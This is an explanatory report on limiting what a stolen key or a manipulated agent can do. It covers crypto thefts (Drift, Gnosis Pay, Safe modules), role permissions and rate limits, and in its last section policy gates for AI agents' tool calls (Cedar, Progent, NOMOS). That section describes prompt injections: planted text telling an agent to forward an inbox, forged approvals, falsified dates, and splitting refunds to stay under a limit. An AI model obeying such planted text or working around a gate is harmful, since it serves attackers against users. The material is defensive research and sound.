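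There appears to be no public report of stETH holders triggering the veto by late 2026. Bitcoinist's *Lido Dao Executes Vote 206 With New Staking Router Parameters* shows that governance continued to work. The possibility of a veto may have deterred bad proposals, or there may have been none to deter. No real attack has tested the assumptions about how quickly holders would react.

### Drift: no delay at all

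Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council whose multisig controlled its admin powers. Any two members could approve an action, which could then take effect immediately. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used this arrangement to take about $285 million. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the theft to North Korean actors.

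The attacker prepared for weeks. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), two council members signed transactions that would hand over control, apparently because misleading requests hid what they were approving. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes because it must refer to a recent block. The attacker instead used a durable nonce, a stored value that replaces this reference and keeps the signature valid until someone changes the value. Durable nonces are meant for uses such as signing on an offline computer, but they let the attacker collect approvals and choose when to use them.

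On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which invalidated the approvals collected so far. By 30 March the attacker had apparently obtained two new ones. On 1 April the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession. The first created a proposal to transfer the admin role and added one approval. The second added the other approval and executed the transfer.

Drift had limits on withdrawals, but the admin could change them. The attacker had already created a token called CVT and traded it back and forth to give it a price history near $1. As the new admin, the attacker made Drift accept CVT as collateral, switched to a price feed that greatly overvalued it, and relaxed the withdrawal limits. The attacker then deposited CVT and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. As at Bybit, the attacker had obtained the signatures the multisig required from signers who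 did not understand what they were approving.

BlockSec argues that a timelock would have given Drift time to detect and block the transfer. That is a reasonable inference, but it assumes somebody would have been reading the queue. The attacker's preparations had left public traces since 23 March, when the first durable nonce accounts appeared, yet nobody stopped the attack. An automatic alert for any queued change of admin would have been much easier to act on than those traces. A separate delay on loosening the withdrawal limits might also have helped, though this too is an inference. Even with full admin powers, the attacker would have had to stay within the old limits until the delay ended.

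Drift also needed approvals that expire. A timelock sets the earliest time an action can run, but an old approval becomes dangerous if there is no deadline for using it. BlockSec recommends approvals that lapse after a set period or that signers can revoke. A deceived signer then has a chance to correct the mistake, and an attacker cannot keep the signature indefinitely and use it when convenient.

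### Gnosis Pay: forged requests in the queue

A delay module is a timelock attached to a single wallet. Gnosis Pay issues payment cards linked to customers' own Safe wallets. It used a delay module from a set of add-ons called Zodiac, together with a role module, which limits what each key may do. On 1 June 2026, attackers used a flaw in these modules to queue withdrawals from wallets they did not own.

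In *Post-Mortem*, the company's account of the attack, Youngman (2026) explains the flaw. Some approvals come from smart contracts, which have no private key and so cannot sign in the usual way. Under a standard called ERC-1271, the module instead calls the contract to check whether a signature is valid, and the contract returns a fixed code if it is. A call to a contract produces both returned data and a success or failure status, and a failed call can still return data.

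The module looked only at the data. The attackers deployed a contract that failed on purpose while returning the code for "valid", and the module accepted the forged approval. The old check amounted to:

`answer == VALID_CODE`

The repair added one condition:

`success && answer == VALID_CODE`

The flaw had been in Zodiac's code since October 2023. A longer delay would not have fixed it, because the module was delaying requests it should have rejected. A longer delay might have given the owners more time to object, but only if they had a way to notice withdrawals they had not requested.

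Gnosis Pay's monitoring raised the alarm at 06:17 UTC, when it flagged the first large unauthorised transfer. This suggests that the alarm was triggered by money leaving the wallets, not by requests entering the queue, so the delay may have given the company little or no warning. Engineers found the cause by 08:06, and the company took its card services offline. The attackers had taken about $1.5 million, and about $300,000 more was stuck in wallets that nobody could access. Gnosis covered the losses and extended its audits to outside code it depends on, such as the Zodiac modules.

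## How can a key be given only part of an account's power?

A timelock delays harmless and harmful actions alike. A scoped permission lets a key's holder act at once, but limits which actions they can take, on which targets, in what amounts or at what times. A company might want such a key for a bookkeeper who pays one supplier, or for an AI agent that trades between two tokens. It can set up the key with a role module on a multisig, with a session key on a smart account, or through a service that holds the key and signs only the transactions a policy allows.

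### A role with an allowance

Zodiac Roles is a module for Safe wallets from the developer group Gnosis Guild. A module is a contract that a wallet's owners authorise to send transactions from the wallet. The owners define a role in the module and assign keys to it. When a transaction request comes from one of those keys, the module checks it against the role's rules and either passes it to the wallet or rejects it.

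Take a company whose Safe requires three of five signatures. It wants its bookkeeper to pay a supplier in USDC, a digital dollar, without collecting signatures each time. It could give the bookkeeper's key this role:

| Part of the request | Rule |
|---|---|
| Contract | The USDC token contract |
| Function | `transfer` |
| Recipient | The supplier's address |
| Amount | No more than the remaining allowance |

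The module can apply these rules because it decodes the raw call into its separate parameters and tests each one, as Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* explains. The allowance needs a little memory as well. According to Gnosis Guild's *Allowances*, the module stores the unused balance, the amount and interval of each refill, the time of the last refill, and a maximum at which refilling stops. If the company sets a refill of 1,000 USDC a day and a maximum of 10,000, the stored balance is b, and n whole days have passed since the last refill, the bookkeeper can spend:

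min(10,000, b + 1,000 × n)

On Monday the allowance is at its full 10,000 and the bookkeeper pays 7,000, which leaves 3,000. By Wednesday the allowance has grown to 5,000, so a request for 6,000 reverts and a request for 5,000 goes through. After a month without payments, the bookkeeper can spend 10,000, not 30,000. A transfer of even one dollar to any other address reverts, however much allowance remains. A call to `approve`, the function that lets someone else withdraw tokens later, also reverts because the role doesn't include it. A failed transaction doesn't reduce the allowance.

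A thief with this key could only pay the supplier early. Trading keys are harder to confine. Gnosis Guild gives the example of a role that may swap two tokens, WETH and DAI, in one pool on the exchange Balancer, with the wallet as both sender and recipient. Without the recipient rule, the key's holder could sell the wallet's tokens and collect the proceeds. Even with the rule, a thief might distort the pool's price, make the wallet trade at a loss and profit by trading against it. Roles can also check the ratio between the amounts paid and received, but checking it against the market price requires a price source, and the rule is only as reliable as that source.

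The ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, uses Roles to restrict karpatkey, the firm that manages its endowment. Karpatkey can execute only transactions that fit a policy the DAO has voted on. ENS DAO's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* proposed moving to the second version of Roles and deleting permissions for obsolete actions and services. Such deletions are easy to neglect because an unused permission causes no trouble until someone steals a key that has it.

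### The way around the multisig

A Safe wallet accepts transactions from its owners or from modules. It checks that enough owners have signed a transaction they send, but when a module sends one, it checks only that the owners have enabled that module. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* lists this among the product's benefits because owners no longer have to approve every transaction.

The owners' threshold therefore does not protect against anything the module permits. If a thief again has an independent 1% chance a year of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining three of the five owners' keys is about 0.001%, but the chance of obtaining the one key that a module accepts is still 1%. An unrestricted module could even make the wallet change its own settings to replace the owners. The owners can remove a module with their usual number of signatures, but they have to do it before the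 thief acts.

In May 2026 an attacker used this route to take about $3.2 million from 86 Safe wallets in two hours. The owners had all enabled SquidRouterModule, a third-party module with no official connection to the Squid Router service. According to the security firm Halborn, one of the module's functions treated a request as legitimate if the caller supplied a fixed string. Anyone could read that string in the module's published source code. The attacker supplied it with their own instructions, which the module passed on to the wallets.

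The attacker swapped the stolen funds for a newly created token called "u" in pools the attacker controlled, then emptied the pools. A role that fixes the recipient but not the pool or the price could allow a swap like this.

Five months later, two Safe wallets lost 114.09 ether, worth about $305,000, through a similar flaw in another outside module, which accepted requests from any caller (Maldonado, 2026, *Safe nuevamente bajo ataque pierde 305.000 dólares en criptoactivos*). The forged requests at Gnosis Pay had also entered through modules, including Roles. Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026), a guide for affected users, listed Roles versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as vulnerable and recommended removing the module, but noted that some teams couldn't do so immediately because their daily operations ran through it.

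A module can work correctly and still let a thief take funds. On 16 November 2026 someone took about $6.45 million from a Safe through its Roles module. Whale Alert's *Safe wallet reportedly drained of $6.45M after likely role member key compromise* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Cointelegraph, describes the wallet's permissions as too broad. Zodiac said that the module had worked as intended and that a thief had probably obtained the key of a long-standing role member. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) cites a blockchain investigator, Specter, who called the module compromised or misconfigured.

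Both accounts agree that the money was taken through the module, and anyone can check this on the public blockchain. A stolen key is only the likely cause, because that explanation rests mainly on the assessment of Zodiac, which has an interest in showing that its code was not at fault. A role member who took the money deliberately would leave much the same record as someone using a stolen key. Either way, one key had permission to move millions of dollars. Limiting transfers to a fixed recipient would probably have prevented the theft, and a small allowance would have limited the loss.

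### Session keys

A smart account is a wallet whose own code decides which transactions to accept. Its owner can register a session key, a temporary key with limits attached. An application creates the key, and the owner signs one request that names the key, its expiry date, the contracts and functions it may call, and how much it may spend. The application then signs transactions with the session key, and the account checks each one against those limits before executing it. This lets a trading application place orders without asking the owner to approve each one.

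A stolen session key stops working on its expiry date, even if the owner never notices the theft. But if the session may call `approve` on a token contract, a thief can use the key to authorise an outside address, then use that address to withdraw the account's tokens after the session has ended. The spending limit may not prevent this either if it counts only transfers.

Session keys also leave the main key as powerful as before. Since an upgrade in May 2025, ordinary Ethereum accounts can adopt smart account code and issue session keys, but the original private key still has full control of the account.

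### Keys that a company guards

In policy-bound signing, a company keeps the key on its servers, and the restricted user never holds one. The user or AI agent sends the company a request to sign a transaction. The company's software checks the request against the customer's policy and signs only if the policy allows it.

Turnkey's *8 reasons the AI governance toolstack is being built onchain* describes the company's own service of this kind. Turnkey creates keys, checks policies and signs transactions inside enclaves (isolated environments on Amazon's servers), and the private keys never leave them. The policy engine blocks almost every action unless a policy permits it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. Policies can depend on the recipient, the amount, the contract function being called and its inputs. A customer might let an agent deposit money in an approved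 contract but not call that contract's administrative functions, or require a person to approve large payments.

The blockchain doesn't enforce any of this. It receives an ordinary signed transaction and has no record of the policy. If the policy software made a mistake, or if someone got a copy of the key, the network would accept a forbidden payment like any other. Turnkey offers remote attestation, a cryptographic report on which program an enclave is running, so customers don't have to rely only on the company's word. They still have to trust the hardware that produces the report and the people who can change the policy.

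| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Role module | Contract code on the blockchain | The module's code and whoever can change the role |
| Session key | Contract code on the blockchain | The account's code and the holder of the main key |
| Policy-bound signing | A company's server | The company, its hardware and whoever can change the policy |

A product's name is a poor guide to which row applies, since a company could sell "session keys" that only its own server checks. A useful test is to imagine that an attacker controls the company's server. The attacker still can't exceed the allowance if the blockchain enforces it, but may be able to sign anything if only the server does.

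One server-side policy can cover accounts on several blockchains, and the company can change the rules without deploying a new contract. An owner can also combine the two kinds of control, for example by having a service guard the key of a Roles member. A thief who got past the service's policy would still face the module's limits.

### How much can a stolen key take?

Scope rules determine what a thief can do with a key, and a rate limit determines how fast. Let A be the allowance available when the theft begins, r the rate at which it refills, t the time until someone stops the thief, and C whatever remains under the overall cap. The loss L then has an upper bound:

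L ≤ min(C, A + r × t)

The thief can take the available allowance, A, before anyone reacts. After that, the loss grows only as fast as the refill and stops at the cap even if nobody notices. For the bookkeeper's role, with 10,000 available and a refill of 1,000 a day, a three-day theft can move at most 13,000. Quicker detection reduces r × t but not A, so an owner who fears a sudden theft has to keep A small.

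Echo, a blockchain project attacked in May 2026, had no such limit. The attack needed only one admin signature, and no delay, cap or rate limit slowed or contained what followed. In a setup like that, even a fast response may come too late, because an attacker can take everything the key controls in the first transaction.

### Chained rules at ZKsync

ZKsync can combine caps, rate limits and delays because it builds each rule as a separate contract. These contracts, called minter mods, all accept the same kind of minting request, so one can pass a request to the next. ZKsync Association's *[TPP-11] ZKsync Governance System Infrastructure Funding* (2025) set up such a chain to pay for work on the network's governance system. The chain allowed up to 33 million ZK to be minted until 31 December 2026, with a limit of 8 million a month.

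Suppose a service provider wants to mint 200,000 ZK as payment. The request first goes to the provider's capped minter, which checks that the provider may mint and is within its individual cap. It then goes to an operations minter, which the ZKsync Association's governance team runs through a multisig, and then to the rate limiter. If this month's total stays within 8 million, the rate limiter passes the request to a parent minter with the overall 33-million cap, and the parent calls the ZK token contract. If any contract rejects the request, the whole transaction reverts and no tokens are minted.

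Nobody lower in the chain can skip the rate limiter, because the parent accepts requests only from it. The latest capped minter lets an admin change the source from which a contract mints. But if an admin pointed the operations minter straight at the parent, the parent would reject its requests, because that minter has never been given permission. The ZKsync Governance Team still advises monitoring every change of admin or source, and giving the network's Security Council the power to pause each minter.

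The chain's first fault made it too strict. The rate limiter's settings omitted the operations minter's permission to mint, so no provider could receive anything. Token holders had to pass a second proposal, ZKsync Association's *[TPP-13] Assign Minter Role to Gov Infra Capped Minter* (2025), to add the permission. The mistake delayed payments but put no tokens at risk, which is the advantage of a system that blocks anything not expressly allowed.

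Three other mods cover different risks. The delay mod allows time to veto a request. In an example from ZK Nation, a programme's managers use it to reject a request for 200,000 ZK from a provider whose agreement allows 100,000 a month. The eligibility mod accepts requests only from holders of a particular token. The trigger mod mints tokens and then carries out further steps in the same transaction, and it can permanently fix the receiving address. If the address had been fixed, the thief of April 2025 could have created tokens but not collected them. ZK Nation still lists the trigger mod's code and audit as pending.

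A mod's position in the chain also determines which providers it restricts. A rate limiter just below the parent restricts all providers together, while one above a single provider's minter restricts only that provider. An early design by the ZKsync Governance Team set limits at both levels for a rewards programme. The parent could mint 100 ZK in total and at most 1 ZK a day, and the team running one season of the programme had a minter capped at 10 ZK. That team would never hold tokens, because a trigger would send them straight to the contract that distributed the rewards.

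### The 8-million limit

Suppose a thief gains control of ZKsync's operations minter when the full monthly allowance is available and none of the 33 million has gone. If the limit refills continuously over a 30-day month, r is about 267,000 ZK a day. A theft that lasts three days can then reach:

min(33 million, 8 million + 0.267 million × 3) = 8.8 million ZK

A thief could take most of that in the first minute. If legitimate payments had already used 29 million, the cap would limit the loss to 4 million. A thief with only one provider's key could take no more than what remained under that provider's own cap.

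The first draft of the proposal set the limit at 4 million a month. The ZKsync Association doubled it before the vote to allow for spikes in costs and market changes. The budget averages about 2 million a month over the programme's 16 months, so the adopted limit is roughly four times the average need. Doubling the limit also doubled what a thief could take at once, though the total budget stayed the same.

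The limit is also set in tokens, not dollars. At the proposal's price of $0.05, 8 million ZK was worth $400,000. At the $0.015 price used in a later draft, *[TPP-Draft] 2026 ZKsync Protocol & Network Development Allocation*, the same tokens would be worth $120,000. If the price rose, the possible loss would increase without any change to the contract.

That draft also proposed pacing payments differently, with Matter Labs receiving 67 million ZK a month for a year through twelve capped minters with staggered start dates. Token holders could revoke any future minter. No one can raise a capped minter's cap, but a rate limiter's admin can change both its limit and its window. For the governance programme, that admin is a timelock that token holders control by vote, so a thief with the operations team's keys can't use them to raise the limit.

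### Why the window matters

The calculation above assumes that the allowance refills continuously. Many rate limiters use a fixed window, which resets all at once, like a daily spending limit at midnight. A thief who has the key shortly before a monthly reset can mint 8 million ZK in the last minute of one month and another 8 million in the first minute of the next, for a total of 16 million in two minutes without exceeding the limit of 8 million a month.

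Continuous refilling spreads out the second burst but doesn't remove it. In an audit of contracts that issue the token LBTC, OpenZeppelin pointed out that a code comment overstated how strict such a limit was. A minter could use the whole limit at the start of a period, wait while the allowance refilled, and use it again at the end, minting twice the limit within one period. The formula A + r × t gives the same result, 8 million + 8 million, when t is a month.

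A strict rolling window adds up everything minted in the past 30 days, so no 30-day period can ever contain more than 8 million. Here is the most that a thief could mint at ZKsync under each method, starting with a full allowance and an unused cap:

| Time until someone stops the thief | Fixed window | Continuous refill | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 million | 8.02 million | 8 million |
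| 3 days | 16 million | 8.8 million | 8 million |
| 20 days | 16 million | 13.3 million | 8 million |
| 100 days | 33 million | 33 million | 32 million |

The figures for the fixed window assume the worst timing. ZK Nation's documentation describes ZKsync's limit as an amount per period but doesn't specify which kind of window the contract uses, so 16 million is the prudent planning figure for a theft stopped within a few days. If the Security Council could reliably pause the parent minter within an hour, the type of window would matter only for a theft close to a reset.

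Unkey, which builds rate limiters for web services, keeps counts for fixed windows but evaluates them as a sliding window, so a caller can't use the full limit just before a reset and again just after it.

Rate limiters can have faults too. Blobism (2025), in *#48717 [SC-Insight] RateLimiter current capacity can be permanently held at zero*, reported a rounding error in a library for the Algorand blockchain that let an attacker keep the available allowance at zero. Suppose a contract has a limit of 100 units a day and updates the allowance every three seconds. Each update should add about 0.003 units, but a program that works in whole numbers adds 0. If the program also records each update as a refill, updating this often keeps the allowance from ever growing.

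A limit can also fail if it is copied. OpenZeppelin's *Rate Limiter*, a guide to a library for developers, explains that its limiter can't be duplicated because N copies would allow N times the intended amount. If an owner gives ten agents separate allowances of 1,000 each but thinks of the total limit as 1,000, the same thing happens without any bug. In Zodiac Roles, the owner can avoid this by making all ten roles refer to one shared allowance.

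### Automatic stops

The bound on loss depends on t, and t depends on people unless software can stop the outflow. A withdrawal circuit breaker does this for a whole service. It measures the total money being withdrawn across all keys and users, and stops further withdrawals when that total passes a threshold. It can therefore limit a theft that exploits an unknown flaw and requires no stolen key.

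ERC-7265, a 2023 proposal, describes a common circuit breaker design for Ethereum. A service sends all its outgoing tokens through a breaker contract and sets a threshold for each token. If a service holds $100 million and allows a net outflow of 25% in four hours, an attacker who finds a way to withdraw everything can take at most $25 million before the breaker trips. Developers can choose whether the breaker then rejects withdrawals until the service resumes, or takes the tokens into its own custody and releases them after a waiting period, which gives people time to investigate.

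Both choices also affect honest users. In a market panic many people withdraw at once, and the breaker can't distinguish them from a thief. Someone with a large deposit could trip it deliberately by withdrawing their own money. Other contracts may fail if they need tokens immediately and the breaker holds the tokens back. A patient thief could stay just under the threshold in each period and never trip the breaker. Someone also needs the power to restart withdrawals or release the held tokens, which gives attackers another key to steal.

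These costs may help explain why the idea has not become routine in Ethereum services. ERC-7265 appears never to have become a finished standard, so developers who want a breaker have to work out the details themselves.

A narrower design requires a person's approval only for unusually large requests. Spiko, which issues tokens for investment funds, lets an automated key mint up to a daily limit for each token. The contract blocks any request above the limit until a human supervisor approves it with a different key. If nobody reviews the request before its deadline, the contract allows only cancellation. A thief with the automated key can still mint up to the daily limit, but needs the supervisor's approval to mint more. Everyday customers are not locked out while the supervisor decides.

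## How does a policy gate decide on an AI agent's tool call?

A tool gate checks an AI agent's tool calls much as Zodiac Roles checks a key's transactions. The calls may issue refunds, change bookings, send e-mails or delete files. A language model generates them, and text planted in its input can influence what it does.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, includes a gate of this kind, AgentCore Policy, in its service for running agents. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for access rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to put controls where its output turns into a real action.

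### One refund through the gateway

Suppose an online shop runs a customer service agent, and a customer wants $450 back for a faulty camera. The model produces a tool call that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. The software running the agent sends this call to AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. (The gate has no effect on calls that reach the refund system by another route.)

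The gateway turns the call into a request that the policy engine can compare with the rules. Every request in Cedar has four parts:

| Part | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The signed-in caller | The caller's access token |
| Action | The refund tool | The model's tool call |
| Resource | The shop's gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Order number, amount of 450 | The model's tool call |

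The engine returns Allow or Deny, and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool only if the result is Allow. This decision doesn't involve a language model, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent still has to get past the rules.

The model cannot change the caller's identity, because that comes from the token. But it generates the arguments, and a rule can't establish whether they are true. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order and reads the order date from the tool call. An attacker who controls the agent could presumably get a refund on an older order by supplying a more recent date, unless the refund tool checks the date against the shop's own records.

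The gateway also hides tools that the rules would never let the caller use. AWS explains that a tool stays in the agent's list if the rules could allow at least some calls to it, so the refund tool appears even though a request for $600 will fail. AWS describes hiding tools as extra protection, since a model is unlikely to call a tool it has no information about. Blocking forbidden calls matters more, because planted text could supply the name of a hidden tool.

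The gate is a hard control only in ENFORCE mode. In LOG_ONLY mode, which AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends for testing new rules, the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing.

### How Cedar combines rules

This Cedar rule permits refunds under 500:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
)
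when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The first three lines inside the brackets limit the rule to signed-in users and the refund tool, and leave the resource open. The last line adds the condition on the amount, where a small slip can change the rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the limit as "$500 or less", but its sample rule uses the same `< 500` as above, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

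A company may have hundreds of rules, and several may match the same request. Cedar combines them in three steps:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule matches, the answer is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

If the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the gate gives these answers:

| Request | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Answer |
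|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $450, order 30 days old | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $450, order 120 days old | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Refund $600, order 30 days old | No | No | Deny |
| Delete a customer's account | No | No | Deny |

Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so nobody needs to write a rule against deleting accounts. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. A security team can therefore write one `forbid` rule and rely on it, whatever `permit` rules other teams add later.

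Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. Every evaluation therefore finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the rules, and the same request always gets the same answer. These restrictions also make it possible to prove facts about a whole set of rules.

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, for example because it refers to data that the request lacks. Its designers considered denying every request in that case, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could stop an entire application. But skipping a faulty `forbid` rule removes a protection, and a `permit` rule may then let the request through. Cedar reports the error with its decision, so an application can choose to deny such requests. AWS offers a tool that drafts rules from plain English and checks them against the descriptions of the agent's tools, which catches many of these errors in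 advance.

### Ten refunds of 499

The refund rule limits each refund but not their total. The gate denies a single request for $4,990. But if the agent requests $499 ten times, Cedar evaluates each request separately and allows it because it is under $500, so the customer receives the full $4,990.

The gate has worked as designed, but its rule doesn't limit the number of calls, so n calls can total close to 500 × n dollars. With a $50 limit, the same theft would still be possible but would take about a hundred calls. This can also happen without an attacker, since an agent that cannot refund the full amount may try smaller refunds to help.

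The shop needs a running total, like the one in a capped minter. The refund tool could keep this total because it already has a database of orders. AWS has also added rules that depend on earlier calls in the same session, as its *Temporal policies* describes.

### Rules written by hand

Cedar can combine and apply rules, but someone still has to work out what they should be. Writing them by hand is practical when a few rules cover the most damaging mistakes.

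*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four gates written for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error message. In 78% of the failures with the weaker of the two main models tested, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

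Each gate reads the airline's records before the agent changes them. One allows a cancellation only if the booking is eligible, based on the fare, the booking time, the insurance and any flights already taken. The others check baggage charges, keep the number of passengers fixed, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. When a gate blocks a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

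With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Safety measures usually reduce task success somewhat, but τ²-bench scores a run by the final state of the records, so a forbidden cancellation also makes the run fail, and blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task.

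In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most one. The gate looked up the booking instead of relying on what the customer said.

The four gates were not equally useful. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the cancellation gate blocked calls 161 times, always correctly, and accounted for most of the gain. The baggage gate blocked calls 42 times and was wrong in 40 of them, and removing it from a set of five gates raised the success rate. A gate reliably enforces its rule even when the rule is mistaken, so its owner has to check its refusals against real cases.

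The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. The gates blocked at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2. Neither model is current, and newer ones may attempt fewer forbidden changes, so the gates would have less to correct.

Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In eight of τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools reject many forbidden calls, successful runs went from 40 out of 64 without gates to 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests. A company that controls its tools may do better to build the checks into them.

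If one of these gates crashes, the tool call goes through. Like Cedar's skipped rules, this design puts availability ahead of safety. It prevents false refusals, but an attacker who can crash the gate could get past it.

### A new policy for each task

A fixed rule has to suit every task, so if an assistant sometimes needs to send e-mail, the rule may let it do so even while summarising a message that contains an attacker's instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model write a new policy for each task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against that policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

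In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a wider policy. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

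The model that updates the policy also reads this message, and the instruction might persuade it to add permission to send e-mail. Progent therefore sorts each update with a solver, a program that can determine whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ counts as a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a policy update automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model still can't add a permission unnoticed.

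Requiring a person to approve requests for more tools does not determine which requests are legitimate. Alice's to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by e-mail, and both lead to such a request. If the person approves the one prompted by the attacker, the attacker gains access that the solver would have denied.

On AgentDojo, the test suite for prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent automatically approved every policy expansion in that test, to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped none of them. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. Without updates, the initial policies reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly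 few to consider.

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid choices. The purchase is an allowed call whichever product the agent picks.

### Rules compiled from a policy document

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's existing written rules for staff into gate rules before the agent starts work. The compiler splits the policy into clauses. A language model then makes five attempts to match each clause with a condition from a fixed list and with the tools that the condition should govern. Ordinary code checks the results for faults, and the compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

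For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking is in basic economy. The finished gate runs without a language model and takes a few microseconds per decision.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Planted text claiming that the user has approved a transfer may mislead the agent, but the gate records no approval. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on a model for some of its facts while the agent is running, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets a fact wrong, the gate can reach the wrong decision even though it applies the rule correctly. *ActGov* also uses a model to draft the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of failed defences. It then checks the drafts with a solver and sends them to an administrator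 to confirm.

#### Rules that block their own preconditions

A gate enforces a rule as written, even if the rule was extracted badly from the policy. The retail policy in τ²-bench requires agents to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. Some extractions turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no agent could have helped any customer. NOMOS found the error by checking whether a rule blocks the tools that would satisfy its condition, and exempted the two lookup tools.

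Other faulty rules required the customer's approval to check a flight's status, or depended on an argument that the tool did not have. In all, the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 extracted airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail ones (13%). After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped minority results, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate extraction without any of the checks or the vote. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

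These checks catch only certain faults within a single rule. Two rules that each look sound can still block each other's preconditions. A rule can also run without error but have the wrong meaning. In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. To find such errors, NOMOS replays its rules over recordings of an agent running without a gate. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, which showed that it was faulty.

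#### Fewer violations

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled gates with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google. They counted violations among the calls that changed records, using hand-written rules separate from the gate's own:

| Tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

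The rate without the gate is very high partly because the policy is read strictly, so that the customer must approve each change separately. If one approval can cover several announced changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The gate still makes a large difference under this looser reading.

On the airline tasks, the agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Its success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though a gain of that size could be chance. Consistency improved more clearly, with the share of tasks it could complete three times out of three rising from 23% to 37%. The success rate on retail tasks hardly changed.

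About half of the remaining retail violations came from two policy clauses that the compiler did not turn into rules. Unlike Cedar, NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so a missing rule leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. Default deny might not have closed this gap, because a `permit` rule for the refund tool could have left out the same condition.

The source of the rules mattered less than their quality. In the same gate, the compiled airline rules gave a success rate of 47.6%, compared with 42.8% for 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% for rules that a larger commercial model extracted. Only the difference between the compiled and hand-written rules was statistically significant, and barely so. A language model that read the whole conversation before each change did about as well, at 47.2%, but made the runs 74% longer.

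### Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks

AgentDojo's banking tasks come with no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, which NOMOS compiled into three rules. The agent may pay only recipients the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. It may set a new password only if the user supplied it. It may not make any change the user did not ask for.

They then ran Progent on the same tasks and attacks, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent in every case and as Progent's policy writer:

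| Gate | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

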